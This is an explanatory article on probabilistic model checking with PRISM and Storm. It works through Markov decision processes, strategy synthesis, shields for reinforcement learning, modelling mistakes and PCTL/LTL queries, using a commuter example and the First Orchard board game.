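# Probabilistic model checking with PRISM and Storm: computing strategies and shields for sequential decisions

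## What a probabilistic model checker computes

Probabilistic model checking analyses systems whose behaviour depends on both chance and decisions. The user supplies a mathematical model of the system and a requirement in temporal logic, a notation for describing how a system behaves over time. A program called a model checker then computes the probability that the system meets the requirement. If the model leaves decisions open, the program computes the highest or lowest probability that any strategy (a rule for making those decisions) can achieve, along with a strategy that achieves it. The program can also compute averages, such as expected running time or energy use.

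The field grew out of ordinary model checking, in which a program searches every state a system can reach for violations of a requirement. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2025), in *Probabilistic Model Checking*, date the earliest probabilistic work to the 1980s, when computer scientists wanted to prove randomised algorithms correct. These algorithms make random choices to break ties between machines running in parallel, and it is hard to work out by hand how those choices interact with the unpredictable order in which the machines act. In 2005 McIver and Morgan conjectured which starting positions are slowest for one such algorithm, Herman's, and supported the conjecture with model-checking runs. A full proof took more than ten further years. Later users applied probabilistic model checking to wireless protocols, airbags, pacemakers and cell signalling. Recent work increasingly deals with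 robots and other autonomous systems, where the user often wants to generate a controller rather than check an existing design.

Simulation can answer some of the same questions, but it only estimates the answers from sampled runs, while a model checker analyses the whole model. Kwiatkowska and Parker, in *Automated Verification and Strategy Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems*, count this exhaustiveness among the method's key strengths, especially for models that contain choices, because a simulator needs some rule for making those choices before it can sample runs.

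### States, actions and strategies

The standard model for decisions with random outcomes is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a finite set of states $S$ with an initial state $s_0$, a finite set of actions $A$, and a transition function $P$, where $P(s,a,s')$ is the probability of moving to state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. Some actions may be unavailable in some states. The probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so the state must include anything from the past that affects the future.

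Take a commuter with an old car and a poor bus service. There are three states: home, work and stranded. At home the commuter can drive, or wait one more step for a bus, with these chances of ending up in each state:

| Action at home | Work | Still at home | Stranded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive | 0.90 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Wait | 0.38 | 0.60 | 0.02 |

Work and stranded are final. Each has a single action that leads back to the same state.

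A strategy, also called a policy or scheduler, is a rule for choosing an action based on the current state or the whole history so far. "Always wait" is a memoryless strategy because it requires no information beyond the current state, while "wait once, then drive" requires a record of whether the commuter has already waited. A strategy may also choose actions at random.

Once a strategy fixes every choice, only chance determines the next state, and the resulting model is called the induced Markov chain. Under "always wait", this chain has the same three states as the MDP, and every step from home follows the second row of the table. "Wait once, then drive" needs a larger chain with two copies of the home state, one for before the wait and one for after.

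### Reachability probability and expected reward

The reachability probability is the probability of ever arriving in a given set of states. For "drive" the probability of reaching work is 0.9. For "always wait", call it $x$. The commuter either gets to work in the first step or is still at home, facing the same prospects as before, so

$$x = 0.38 + 0.6\,x,$$

which gives $x = 0.38/0.4 = 0.95$. "Wait once, then drive" comes out in between, at $0.38 + 0.6 \times 0.9 = 0.92$. The best probability that any strategy can obtain from a state is the value of that state, and for home it is 0.95. In general, for states that can reach the target but are not in it, the values satisfy

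$$V(s) = \max_{a} \sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\,V(s'),$$

with $V(s)=1$ for target states and $V(s)=0$ for states from which no strategy can reach the target. For the lowest probability, a minimum replaces the maximum.

The commuter has infinitely many strategies, since they could wait any number of times before driving. But Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2022) note in *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* that strategies without memory or randomness are sufficient for reaching a target, so only "drive" and "always wait" need to be compared.

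The model checker computes expected reward in a similar way. A reward structure attaches a number to each action in each state, and the numbers add up along a run. These numbers often represent costs. If each step of the commuter's journey costs one unit, driving costs 1 unit. Waiting, the safer strategy, has an expected cost of $y = 1 + 0.6\,y$, which gives $y = 2.5$, so it is slower on average.

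These figures count steps until the journey ends, whether at work or by the roadside. The expected number of steps until the commuter reaches work, however, is infinite under either strategy. The usual definition, which Kwiatkowska and Parker also adopt, assigns an infinite total to any run that never reaches the target, and even a small chance of such runs makes the average infinite.

### Verification and synthesis

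Given an MDP and a requirement, a model checker can determine whether every strategy meets the requirement (verification) or search for one that does (synthesis).

Suppose the requirement is that the commuter gets stranded with probability at most 0.06. Driving has the highest risk of any strategy, 0.1, so verification fails. Always waiting has the lowest, 0.05, so synthesis succeeds and returns "always wait". Verification would also succeed if the bound were 0.1, and synthesis would fail if it were 0.04, because no strategy has a risk below 0.05.

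For an upper bound on a probability, the maximum over all strategies decides verification and the minimum decides synthesis. For a lower bound, the minimum decides verification and the maximum decides synthesis. Computing one value can therefore solve a problem of each kind. For example, computing a minimum of 0.05 yields a strategy for "at most 0.06" and also verifies that every strategy has a risk of at least 0.05. This is why Kwiatkowska and Parker can say that the two problems have essentially the same solution method. In practice, users often omit the bound and ask for the optimal value directly.

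Which question to ask depends on who makes the choices. In a model of a robot, the designer controls the actions and wants a good strategy. In a model of a network protocol, the choice may stand for the order in which machines happen to act. Nobody controls that order, so the protocol has to work for every possible order. Security analysis uses both readings, because an attack is a strategy for the attacker and a failed verification for the defender. Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe work in which a model checker generated optimal attacks on PINs, each an unexpected sequence of calls to a device's programming interface.

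### From model to answer

*Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck et al., 2026) divides probabilistic model checking into three steps: building the model, checking it, and reading out diagnostic information. It illustrates all three with First Orchard, a children's board game. The players throw a six-sided die. Four faces each name a kind of fruit, and the players pick one piece of that fruit if any is left on the tree. The basket face lets them pick any fruit, and the raven face moves a raven one step closer to the orchard. The players win if they pick all the fruit, four pieces of each kind, before the raven arrives. Their only decision is which fruit to pick when they throw a basket.

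The tool builds an explicit MDP from a compact description of these rules, written in Python or a dedicated modelling language. It starts from the initial state and follows every available action to its possible successors until it finds no new states. For the full game, this produces 22,469 states.

In the second step, the model checker simplifies the MDP where it can and then solves a system of equations like the commuter's, with one unknown per state. The best achievable chance of winning is 0.6314. A second query, on expected reward, gives an average game length of between 20.88 and 22.34 rounds, depending on how the players choose.

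In the diagnostic step, the tool can help explain the value of the initial state by reporting the value of every other state and the action that the optimal strategy takes there. Volk and colleagues illustrate this on a smaller version of the game with two kinds of fruit and only 90 states. In one position where the players have thrown the basket, the strategy picks the fruit that leads to a state with a winning chance of 19/24 (about 0.79) over the one that leads to 20/27 (about 0.74). Extracting this information can slow the computation considerably, but users increasingly depend on it because they feed the strategy into further queries or use it to correct the model.

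### PRISM, Storm and related tools

PRISM and Storm are the main tools discussed below. According to a timeline that the PRISM (2024) team presented at a conference, work on PRISM began in Birmingham in 1998 and the first public release came in 2001. In the same presentation, the team counted more than 400 case studies. The team moved to Oxford in 2007. The software is free and open source, and the download page of PRISM (2026) lists 4.11, first released on 9 October 2026, as the current version. Other tools, including Storm, can also read PRISM's modelling language and property notation.

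Storm is the younger tool, and its developers started at RWTH Aachen University in 2012 and opened the source code in 2017, according to its project page. They wanted a fast C++ core with exchangeable solvers, and a Python interface for people who build their own methods from Storm's parts. The current version, 1.14.0, was announced on 20 August 2026 (Storm, 2026). In the 2019 edition of QComp, a competition between tools of this kind, Storm solved more of the benchmark problems than the other general-purpose tools and was generally faster, as Hensel, Junges and colleagues (2020) report in *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm*. They are Storm's own developers, though their figures come from the competition report. All the tools have changed since then.

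Three other programs come up at particular points:

- mcsta, the model checker of the Modest toolset, also handles probabilistic timed automata, which add clocks to an MDP.
- PET, the Partial Exploration Tool, tries to reach a reliable answer after building only part of the model.
- PRISM-games extends PRISM to models with several players who compete or cooperate. It first appeared in February 2012, and the news page of PRISM lists version 3.2.2 for January 2026.

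### Learning agents, shields and the model

Reinforcement learning addresses the same kind of decision problem. An agent acts in an environment, receives rewards, and over many trials learns a strategy that earns as much reward as possible. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual assumption that the agent knows the states and actions but not the transition probabilities, and can only sample runs, while a model checker is given the probabilities. Reinforcement learning also usually discounts later rewards, so that reaching the goal at step $k$ earns $\gamma^k$ for some factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, whereas a reachability probability counts every run that reaches the goal equally, however late it does so. *The revised practitioner’s guide to MDP model checking algorithms* (Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues, 2026) treats undiscounted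 reachability and expected reward as the key properties for verification. Both PRISM and Storm now support discounting too, PRISM since version 4.11 and Storm since version 1.11.0 (Storm, 2025).

The difference can change which strategy is best. With $\gamma = 0.9$, driving earns the commuter $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$, and always waiting earns $0.9 \times 0.38 / (1 - 0.9 \times 0.6)$, about 0.74. An agent that learned perfectly under this discount would drive, although waiting is more likely to get the commuter to work. Waiting earns more than driving only when $\gamma$ is above roughly 0.963.

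A learning agent has to try actions to find out what they do, and some may be dangerous. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) describes a shield as a component that uses a model to block or overrule an agent's unsafe actions, whatever strategy the agent follows. Model checking computes the risks that the shield uses, such as the lowest achievable probability of ever reaching a bad state after each action.

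Every such guarantee, for a computed strategy or a shield, applies to the real system only as far as the model is right. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, warn that a shield cannot prevent a danger that its model leaves out. Even a model with the right states and actions may have the wrong probabilities. Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, point out that probabilities are often not known precisely in practice, for instance when they are estimated from data. In the commuter example, a small error is enough to change which strategy is best. Suppose that each step of waiting really has a 0.08 chance of getting stranded instead of 0.02, and a 0.32 chance of reaching work instead of 0.38. Always waiting then succeeds with probability $0.32/0.4 = 0.8$, which makes it the worst strategy the commuter could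 follow, even though the model checker correctly reported it as the best in its model.

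## Describing the decision problem as a model

The commuter's problem fits in a two-row table, but most decision problems have too many states to list by hand. The modeller instead writes a short description of how the state changes, and a program generates the states from it. First Orchard, the board game in the Storm tutorial by Volk and colleagues, is a convenient example because it has thousands of states but few rules.

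### From rules to states

In the full game, the players have to clear four trees, with four pieces of fruit each, before the raven covers the five steps to the orchard. The state has to record whatever affects the rest of the game: the number of pieces on each tree, the raven's distance, and the result of the current throw, with a special value for "not thrown yet". Volk and colleagues leave out the fruit in the basket, because the trees already determine it. They also leave out the number of players, because the players cooperate and a single player who makes every decision has the same options. As a rule, a modeller can drop a detail if two situations that differ only in that detail offer the same choices, with the same chances and rewards, from then on.

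Each round takes two steps in the model. The first is the throw, which has one action and six equally likely outcomes. The second is the response, where the players have a choice only if the die shows the basket and more than one kind of fruit is left. A single step would give the same best chance of winning if the players announced before each throw which fruit they would take if the basket came up. But the two-step version follows the rules more closely and shows choices only where the players have them, which makes mistakes easier to spot.

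The number of states is easy to check by hand. Each tree holds between zero and four pieces of fruit, which gives $5^4 = 625$ combinations, and in 624 of them some fruit is left. With the raven one to five steps away, there are $624 \times 5 = 3{,}120$ unfinished positions. Each accounts for seven states, one before the throw and one for each face of the die. The game can also end in 629 states, of which five are wins, one for each distance of the raven, and 624 are losses. The total is $3{,}120 \times 7 + 629 = 22{,}469$, the number that Storm reports. The tutorial's small version, with two kinds of fruit, two pieces of each, a raven two steps away and a die with four equally likely outcomes, has $16 \times 5 + 10 = 90$ states by the same calculation. If each round were modelled as a single step, the full game would need only 3,749 states.

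The probabilities are easy to find here because the die is symmetrical. Elsewhere the modeller usually has to estimate them from data or take them from a specification. A modeller who is unsure of a probability can declare it in PRISM as a constant without a value and repeat the analysis over a range of values. Both PRISM and Storm also accept an interval in place of an exact probability.

### The PRISM language

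A model in the PRISM language consists of variables and guarded commands. According to PRISM's manual, a command has the form

`[action] guard -> prob_1 : update_1 + ... + prob_n : update_n;`

The guard is a condition on the current state. Wherever it holds, the command is available, and each update gives the new values of some variables, with a prime marking the new value. Variables that an update does not mention keep their values. The following file describes the small Orchard game and generates its 90 states:

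```
mdp                                // choices and chance
const int N = 2;                   // pieces per tree at the start
formula over = (apples=0 & cherries=0) | steps=0;

module players
  die : [0..4] init 0;             // 0 means "not thrown yet"
  [throw]  die=0 & !over -> 1/4:(die'=1) + 1/4:(die'=2)
                          + 1/4:(die'=3) + 1/4:(die'=4);
  [apple]  die=1 | die=3 -> (die'=0);    // apple face or basket
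  [cherry] die=2 | die=3 -> (die'=0);    // cherry face or basket
  [raven]  die=4         -> (die'=0);
  [stay]   die=0 & over  -> true;        // finished: nothing changes
endmodule

module orchard
  apples   : [0..N] init N;
  cherries : [0..N] init N;
  steps    : [0..2] init 2;              // distance of the raven
  [apple]  apples>0           -> (apples'=apples-1);
  [apple]  apples=0 & die=1   -> true;   // empty tree: pick nothing
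  [cherry] cherries>0         -> (cherries'=cherries-1);
  [cherry] cherries=0 & die=2 -> true;
  [raven]  steps>0            -> (steps'=steps-1);
endmodule

label "won" = apples=0 & cherries=0;
rewards "rounds"
  [throw] true : 1;                      // one unit per throw
endrewards
```

When the die shows the basket (`die=3`) and both trees have fruit, the guards for `apple` and `cherry` both hold. In an MDP, the modeller expresses a choice by using overlapping guards.

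A module can read every variable but change only its own. Modules synchronise through shared action names. Because `apple` appears in both modules, the two commands run in the same step, and only when both are available. Picking an apple therefore both resets the die and takes a piece off the tree. The `throw` action appears in one module only, so it runs without the other module. If two synchronised commands both have random outcomes, PRISM multiplies their probabilities.

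A label names a set of states so that a goal can refer to it. The reward structure here assigns rewards to actions, but PRISM also allows rewards on states. The tutorial's PRISM version of the game gives a reward of 1 to every state in which the die has not been thrown yet, including the finished states. The average number of rounds until the game ends is still correct because counting stops when the game ends, whereas a total over the endless run would be infinite.

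### Building the model in Python

Stormvogel is a Python library for people who find the established tools hard to learn. The user describes the MDP with ordinary Python functions. For the commuter, two are enough:

```
def available_actions(s):
    return ["drive", "wait"] if s == "home" else ["stay"]

def delta(s, a):
    if a == "drive":
        return [(0.90, "work"), (0.10, "stranded")]
    if a == "wait":
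        return [(0.38, "work"), (0.60, "home"), (0.02, "stranded")]
    return [(1, s)]
```

The library's `build_bird` generates the states from these two functions. Similar functions define the labels and rewards. Stormvogel's *Building MDPs* shows a second method, in which the user creates every state and transition explicitly.

Writing the model in Python reduces repetition. The tutorial's Python version of Orchard takes the list of fruit types as a parameter, while its PRISM version repeats nearly identical commands for each type and would need new ones for a fifth. However, several model checkers read PRISM files directly, and converting a Stormvogel model for Storm takes some extra time. PRISM treats two states as the same if all their variables have the same values, but in Python the modeller can use any object as a state and is responsible for how the program decides whether two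 objects are equal.

### Exchange formats: JANI and UMB

A new tool needs models to work on, but writing a parser for an existing language is a large and tedious job, according to *Effective Stochastic Automata Model Checking by Interval Abstraction (extended version)* (2026). The developers of several tools therefore defined the JANI format in 2016. *An Overview of Modest Models and Tools for Real Stochastic Timed Systems* (2022) explains that programs generate JANI files from other languages and that people are not meant to write them by hand. Like a PRISM file, a JANI file describes components with variables, guards and synchronised actions, but it uses JSON, a data format that most programming languages can read. *AS2FM* (2025), for example, translates robot software into JANI, with one MDP for each component. Storm reads every discrete- and continuous-time model type in JANI except timed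 and hybrid automata, according to *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (2024).

The Unified Markov Binary format (UMB) stores the finished MDP instead of the description that generated it. Andriushchenko, Hartmanns and colleagues (2026), in *UMB*, divide a model into states, choices and branches, where a branch is one possible outcome of a choice. The file is an archive of number lists with an index. If home, work and stranded are states 0, 1 and 2, the main lists for the commuter are:

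| List | Contents |
|---|---|
| First choice of each state | 0, 2, 3, 4 |
| First branch of each choice | 0, 2, 5, 6, 7 |
| Target of each branch | 1, 2, 1, 0, 2, 1, 2 |
| Probability of each branch | 0.9, 0.1, 0.38, 0.6, 0.02, 1, 1 |

The first list begins with 0 and 2, so home has choices 0 (driving) and 1 (waiting). In the second list, driving has branches 0 and 1, which lead to work with probability 0.9 and to stranded with probability 0.1. The last number in both lists only marks the end.

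PRISM has supported UMB since version 4.10 and Storm since version 1.12, and the developers of mcsta have rebuilt their tool around it. Before UMB, each tool had its own text format for finished models, and people often moved models between tools by writing out every state in the PRISM language, which produced huge files that were slow to read. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that, on 36 benchmark models, Storm loaded a UMB file much faster than it could build the same model from a PRISM or JANI description.

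The format also lets users combine tools. For a model of an attack on Bitcoin, Storm generated 11,475 states, merged equivalent ones to leave 7,551, and wrote the file, all in under three seconds. Then mcsta, which has a better algorithm for this kind of model, answered the query in 13 seconds. Storm alone had not answered it after two minutes, when the run was stopped.

### Common faults and how to find them

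A model can load without errors and still describe the wrong problem. *Formal Modeling in Software Engineering with LLMs* (2026), a literature review, describes a system in which language models write formal models. Many of the first drafts compile but fail some requirements, and the system uses counterexamples to correct them. Human modellers make the same kind of mistake, and four faults are especially common.

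A deadlock is a state in which no command is available. Suppose the modeller of the small Orchard game forgets the two lines for empty trees. When the die shows an apple and none are left, `players` has a command available for the `apple` action but `orchard` does not, so the game deadlocks. By default, PRISM prints a warning and adds a loop from the state to itself. The game then stays in that state forever, which counts as not winning, and the computed best chance of winning is 0.375 instead of the correct 0.571.

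The switch `-nofixdl` turns the warning into an error, and the query `E[F "deadlock"]` produces a path from the initial state to a deadlock. If the model is too large to build, PRISM's simulator can generate random runs until one reaches a deadlock. The modeller can also look at a drawing of the model for states whose only arrow leads back to themselves, which in Orchard should be true only of finished states.

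**Unintended choices.** If the modeller writes the throw as four separate commands, one for each face, their guards overlap, so the strategy chooses the face and the best chance of winning becomes 1. If the file began with `dtmc`, the keyword for a Markov chain, the same four commands would describe a fair die, because PRISM would pick among the available commands with equal probability.

A misspelt action name can have a similar effect, because it stops two modules from synchronising. The tutorial's PRISM version of Orchard contains a harmless example. One module uses the name `nochoice` and another uses `noChoice`, so the `noChoice` command is available on its own whenever the trees are empty. This adds a loop to each of the five winning states, so a printout in the tutorial shows 29,354 choices instead of the 29,349 that follow from the rules of the game. The same mistake in `moveRaven`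 would be serious, because moving the raven would become optional and the best strategy would never do it.

PRISM's simulator lists the available transitions at every step, and Stormvogel draws each action as a box below its state. In Orchard, if a state without a basket throw has two actions, that is a sign of a fault.

**States can be wrongly treated as equal** in Python if the equality function ignores something that matters. If it ignores the raven's distance, the state after a raven move looks the same as the state before the throw, so the builder links the move back to that earlier state. The raven never arrives, and the players always win. The small game would have 41 states instead of 90, which a count by hand would reveal. In a drawing, the arrow for the raven's move would lead back to the start of the round, and in a simulated run the raven's distance would never fall. The opposite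 mistake, treating identical situations as different, makes the model larger than necessary and sometimes infinite.

**Unbounded counters.** To measure how long the Orchard game lasts, a modeller might add a variable that counts rounds. But the players can keep rolling a fruit whose tree is empty, so the number of rounds has no upper limit and the model has infinitely many states. A reward structure counts rounds without adding states. PRISM normally requires a range for every integer variable, although its explicit engine, which lists states one by one, accepts unbounded variables if the model can reach only finitely many states. Stormvogel has a default limit of 10,000 states. The full Orchard game exceeds this limit even when modelled correctly, so the user has to raise it. In a simulated run, an unbounded counter keeps growing while the other variables return to earlier values.

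Random runs can miss a fault that occurs only in rare situations, and a drawing of 22,469 states is unreadable. Volk and colleagues therefore start with the 90-state version, where a person can follow every arrow, and obtain the full game by changing the parameters. For larger models, Stormvogel lets the user click from a state to its successors. PMC-VIS, a browser tool described in *Backward Responsibility in Transition Systems Beyond Safety* (2025), can filter states by their variables' values and includes an editor for the PRISM code.

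## Stating the goal in temporal logic

Once the model is ready, the user writes the goal as a query. Storm's *Properties* describes the tool's query language as an extended subset of PRISM's, so most queries work in both tools. This one computes the players' best chance of winning the full Orchard game:

`Pmax=? [ F "PlayersWon" ]`

`F` stands for "finally", and `F "PlayersWon"` is true of a run that reaches a state labelled `PlayersWon`. `P` is the probability of such runs, and `max=?` tells the model checker to compute the highest value that any strategy can achieve, which is 0.6314. The user can write a condition on the model's variables, such as `apple=0`, instead of a label. The user can also replace `max=?` with a bound, as in `P>=0.6`, to get a true or false result.

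The square brackets contain a condition on runs. These are the basic operators:

| Formula | True of a run if |
|---|---|
| `X a` | `a` holds in the next state |
| `F a` | `a` holds now or in some later state |
| `G a` | `a` holds in every state |
| `a U b` | `b` holds at some point, and `a` holds in every state before that |
| `F<=k a` | `a` holds within `k` steps |

Kwiatkowska and colleagues use the "until" operator `U` for a robot that must reach its goal without entering a hazardous location. The query is `Pmax=? [ !"hazard" U "goal" ]`, where `!` means "not".

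### Rewards, limits and conditions

For an expected reward, `R` replaces `P`, and the name of a reward structure follows in braces. The longest average Orchard game that any strategy can produce is

`R{"rounds"}max=? [ F "PlayersWon" | "RavenWon" ]`

where `|` means "or". The result is 22.34 rounds, and with `min` it is 20.88. Two other forms don't need a target: `C<=k` adds up the reward over the first `k` steps, and `I=k` takes only the reward of the state at step `k`, such as the length of a queue after 200 steps.

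A reward can also serve as a limit. `Pmax=? [ F{"rounds"}<=20 "PlayersWon" ]` is the best chance of winning within 20 rounds. Storm's *Step Two*, the notebook version of the Orchard tutorial, gives these results:

| Rounds allowed | Best chance of winning |
|---|---|
| 15 | 0 |
| 16 | 0.0042 |
| 20 | 0.2099 |
| 25 | 0.5499 |
| 30 | 0.6228 |

The players must pick 16 pieces of fruit and can pick at most one per round, so they cannot win in fewer than 16 rounds. Each row gives a separate maximum, and different rows may need different strategies. PRISM lists reward limits of this kind as unsupported. But every round in this model takes exactly two steps, so the step limit `F<=40` is equivalent to 20 rounds and works in both tools.

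A conditional query considers only the runs that meet a second condition. For the games in which the raven comes within one step of the orchard, Volk and colleagues write

`Pmax=? [ F "PlayersWon" || F "RavenOneAway" ]`

and obtain 0.3198. For each strategy, this is the probability that both events happen divided by the probability that the raven gets that close. The strategy influences both numbers, so the best strategy for this query need not be the one that wins most often overall. The double bar is easy to mistype. With a single bar the query would mean "the players win or the raven comes within one step", which has probability 1, because the raven cannot win without passing that point.

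### Several goals at once

Goals can conflict. Suppose the players want a long game but also want to win at least 60% of the time:

`multi(R{"rounds"}max=? [ F ("PlayersWon" | "RavenWon") ], P>=0.60 [ F "PlayersWon" ])`

The answer is 21.79 rounds, about half a round less than without the second goal. If every goal has a bound, Storm reports whether a single strategy can meet them all. If several goals have `=?` instead, it returns the Pareto curve, the combinations of values where no goal can improve without another getting worse.

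The commuter from the first example shows how the computation works. Suppose they want the shortest average journey with at most a 0.07 chance of getting stranded. Driving immediately is too risky, and always waiting is slower than necessary. Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, in *Automated Verification Techniques for Probabilistic Systems*, turn such problems into linear programs, whose variables are the expected number of times that the strategy takes each action. Call these $y_d$ for driving and $y_w$ for waiting. The task is to minimise $y_d + y_w$ subject to

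$$y_d + y_w = 1 + 0.6\,y_w, \qquad 0.1\,y_d + 0.02\,y_w \le 0.07.$$

The equation counts one visit to the home state at the start, plus one for each wait that leaves the commuter there. The inequality limits the risk. The solution is $y_w = 1.5$ and $y_d = 0.4$, which gives an average of 1.9 steps. The commuter should therefore drive with probability $0.4/1.9$, or about 0.21, whenever they are at home. The best strategy without randomisation is to wait twice and then drive, which takes 1.96 steps on average.

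### PCTL and nested probabilities

Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) is the part of the language in which each `P` has a bound and contains a single temporal operator, applied to conditions on states. A `P` with a bound holds in a state if the probability from that state meets the bound under every strategy. This makes it a condition on states, so one `P` can appear inside another.

Take the basket throw from the small Orchard game that leaves the players with a 0.79 chance of winning if they pick an apple but only 0.74 if they pick the cherry. The formula `P>=0.75 [ F "won" ]` is therefore false in this state. It is true once they have picked the apple, because no later choice can then bring their chance below 0.79. The nested query

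`Pmax=? [ F P>=0.75 [ F "won" ] ]`

gives the best chance of ever reaching a position from which the players win with probability at least 0.75, however they play from there. It comes to 0.663, compared with 0.571 for winning, since players can still lose from a good position. A formula without nesting can describe which states a run visits, but not how promising those states are.

The model checker evaluates a nested formula from the inside out. It finds all states where the inner formula holds, treats that formula as a label on them, and moves on to the next operator. Forejt and colleagues give an example from reliability in which a system that has stopped working will, with probability 1, reach a state where its chance of working for the next 100 time units is more than 0.99.

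Nesting `P` operators suits verification better than synthesis. Each inner `P` applies to all strategies again, so the formula does not describe what happens under a single strategy. No algorithm can decide in general whether there is a single strategy under which a whole PCTL formula holds. The problem becomes decidable if all the probability bounds are 0 or 1, but even then the strategy may need infinite memory.

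### LTL and the automaton

PCTL cannot combine two temporal operators in one condition on a run. Suppose a robot has to visit rooms A and B, in any order. The formula `P>=0.5 [ F "a" ] & P>=0.5 [ F "b" ]` does not express this. A robot that tosses a fair coin and then visits only one of the rooms satisfies the formula, because it reaches each room with probability 0.5, but it never visits both.

Linear temporal logic (LTL) allows any combination of the operators, so the goal can be written as `Pmax=? [ (F "a") & (F "b") ]`. LTL can also describe behaviour that never ends. `G F a` means that `a` holds infinitely often, `F G a` means that `a` holds forever from some point on, and `G (a => F b)` means that whenever `a` holds, `b` holds then or later.

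Now suppose that the robot starts in a depot, where it can stay or drive to either room. Each drive to a room has a 0.1 chance of a permanent breakdown, and the way back is safe. The MDP has four states: depot, room A, room B and broken. None of them shows which rooms the robot has already visited, so the model checker translates the formula into an automaton that keeps track:

| Automaton state | Next state in room A | Next state in room B |
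|---|---|---|
| Neither visited | Only A visited | Only B visited |
| Only A visited | Only A visited | Both visited |
| Only B visited | Both visited | Only B visited |
| Both visited | Both visited | Both visited |

In the depot or after a breakdown, the automaton stays in its current state. It is deterministic, which means each input leads to exactly one next state.

An automaton for LTL must accept or reject infinite runs, so reaching a final state is not enough in general. A common type is the deterministic Rabin automaton, which has a list of pairs $(L_i, K_i)$ of sets of automaton states. It accepts a run if the run visits $L_i$ only finitely often and $K_i$ infinitely often for at least one pair. Here one pair is enough, with $L_1$ empty and $K_1$ containing only "both visited".

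Next, we form the product of the MDP and the automaton. Its states are pairs $(s,q)$ of an MDP state and an automaton state. Action $a$ leads from $(s,q)$ to $(s',q')$ with probability $P(s,a,s')$ if $q'$ is the automaton's next state when the robot enters $s'$, and with probability 0 otherwise. Because the automaton is deterministic, every run of the MDP corresponds to exactly one run of the product, with the same probability. In this example, the robot can reach 12 of the 16 possible pairs. For instance, it cannot reach the pair in which it is in room B but has visited only room A.

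### End components

What matters for acceptance is what a run does forever, and this is where end components come in. An end component consists of a set of states and, for each of them, at least one of its available actions, such that

- no outcome of these actions leaves the set, and
- these actions can lead from any state in the set to any other.

A strategy can keep a run inside an end component forever and visit each of its states infinitely often. Conversely, under any strategy, the states and actions that a run repeats infinitely often form an end component with probability 1.

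The product has eight end components, each with a single state. Four consist of the depot with the action "stay", one for each automaton state, and the other four consist of the broken robot. The depot and room A do not form an end component together, because the drive between them can end in a breakdown.

An end component is accepting if, for some pair, it contains a state from $K_i$ and none from $L_i$. Two of the eight are accepting. In both, the two rooms have been visited, and the robot is either at the depot or broken. The broken case counts because the formula does not require the robot to keep working. The maximum probability of satisfying an LTL formula equals the maximum probability of reaching an accepting end component in the product, so the problem reduces to ordinary reachability. The robot has to complete two risky drives, so the maximum probability is $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$.

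For this formula, the model checker could have just looked for product states in which both rooms have been visited, because nothing can make the formula false after that. It needs end components for goals such as `(G F "a") & (G F "b")`, which requires the robot to keep visiting both rooms forever. A robot that keeps driving eventually breaks down, so no end component contains a room, and the maximum probability of achieving this goal is 0.

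To find the minimum probability that a formula holds, the model checker computes the maximum probability of its negation and subtracts that from 1. A simpler method works for requirements that a finite run can violate. Forejt and colleagues consider a controller that should send a warning before it shuts down a machine but fails to with probability 0.2. An ordinary finite automaton detects the violation, and the maximum probability of reaching its error state is 0.2, so the requirement holds with probability at least 0.8.

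### When a strategy needs memory or randomisation

In the product, the best strategy needs no memory. From the depot, it sends the robot to B if only A has been visited, and to A if only B has. These are different actions in the same state of the original MDP, so the robot has to remember where it has been. If it always chooses the same room, it visits both with probability 0. The best strategy without memory is to toss a fair coin each time, which succeeds with probability 0.736 instead of 0.81. The automaton provides the memory the robot needs. The robot updates the automaton state as it moves and uses it to choose each action.

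The requirements for the main types of goal, as Kwiatkowska and Parker and Forejt and colleagues describe them, are:

| Goal | Memory | Randomisation |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a target, or optimise the expected reward until then | No | No |
| The same within a number of steps | Steps used so far | No |
| One LTL formula | Automaton state | No |
| Several reachability goals whose targets are final states | No | Sometimes |
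| Several LTL formulas | Automaton states, and sometimes more | Sometimes |

The commuter needs memory once there is a step limit, because the best choice at home then depends on how many steps are left. With no limit, always waiting is best. To get to work within two steps, they should wait on the first step and drive on the second, which succeeds with probability 0.92. A reward limit also requires memory, and a conditional query can require the strategy to remember whether the condition has already occurred.

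Kwiatkowska and Parker give an example where randomisation helps with LTL goals. Their robot should avoid a hazard and visit a certain location infinitely often. If the two requirements are combined in a single formula, the robot can satisfy it with probability at most 0.1. If they are separate goals, and the robot must avoid the hazard with probability at least 0.7, it can achieve the repeated visits with probability 41/180, or about 0.228. To do so, it goes east with probability 0.32 and south with probability 0.68 in its first state. The probability of achieving the repeated visits is higher than 0.1 because a run counts towards them even if the robot enters the hazard on the way.

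### How the cost grows

For PCTL, the running time is polynomial in the size of the MDP and linear in the size of the formula. A short formula can still take a long time to check if it contains a large step limit, since a limit of one million adds only seven digits to the formula but can require up to a million rounds of computation.

For LTL, the time is still polynomial in the size of the MDP but doubly exponential in the length of the formula, because the automaton can be that large. Even the goal of visiting $n$ rooms in any order needs $2^n$ automaton states, one for each set of rooms already visited. With ten rooms, the product can have 1,024 times as many states as the MDP. Forejt and colleagues note that in practice the formula and its automaton are usually much smaller than the MDP.

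### Goals that do not mean what the user intended

A query can run without errors but compute something other than what the user intended, often because the user confused maximum and minimum. If an MDP query requests a number, Storm requires the user to specify `min` or `max`. If the query has a bound, Storm checks by default whether the bound holds for every strategy. In the small Orchard game, the best strategy wins with probability 0.571 and the worst with 0.556, so `P>=0.57 [ F "won" ]` is false even though the players can achieve 0.57. To find out whether some strategy is good enough, the user can compute `Pmax=?` and compare it with the bound.

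The mistake is more dangerous when nobody controls the choices, as in a network protocol. `Pmin=? [ F "failure" ]` then gives the probability of failure under the most favourable order of events, and the user needs `Pmax=?` for the worst order.

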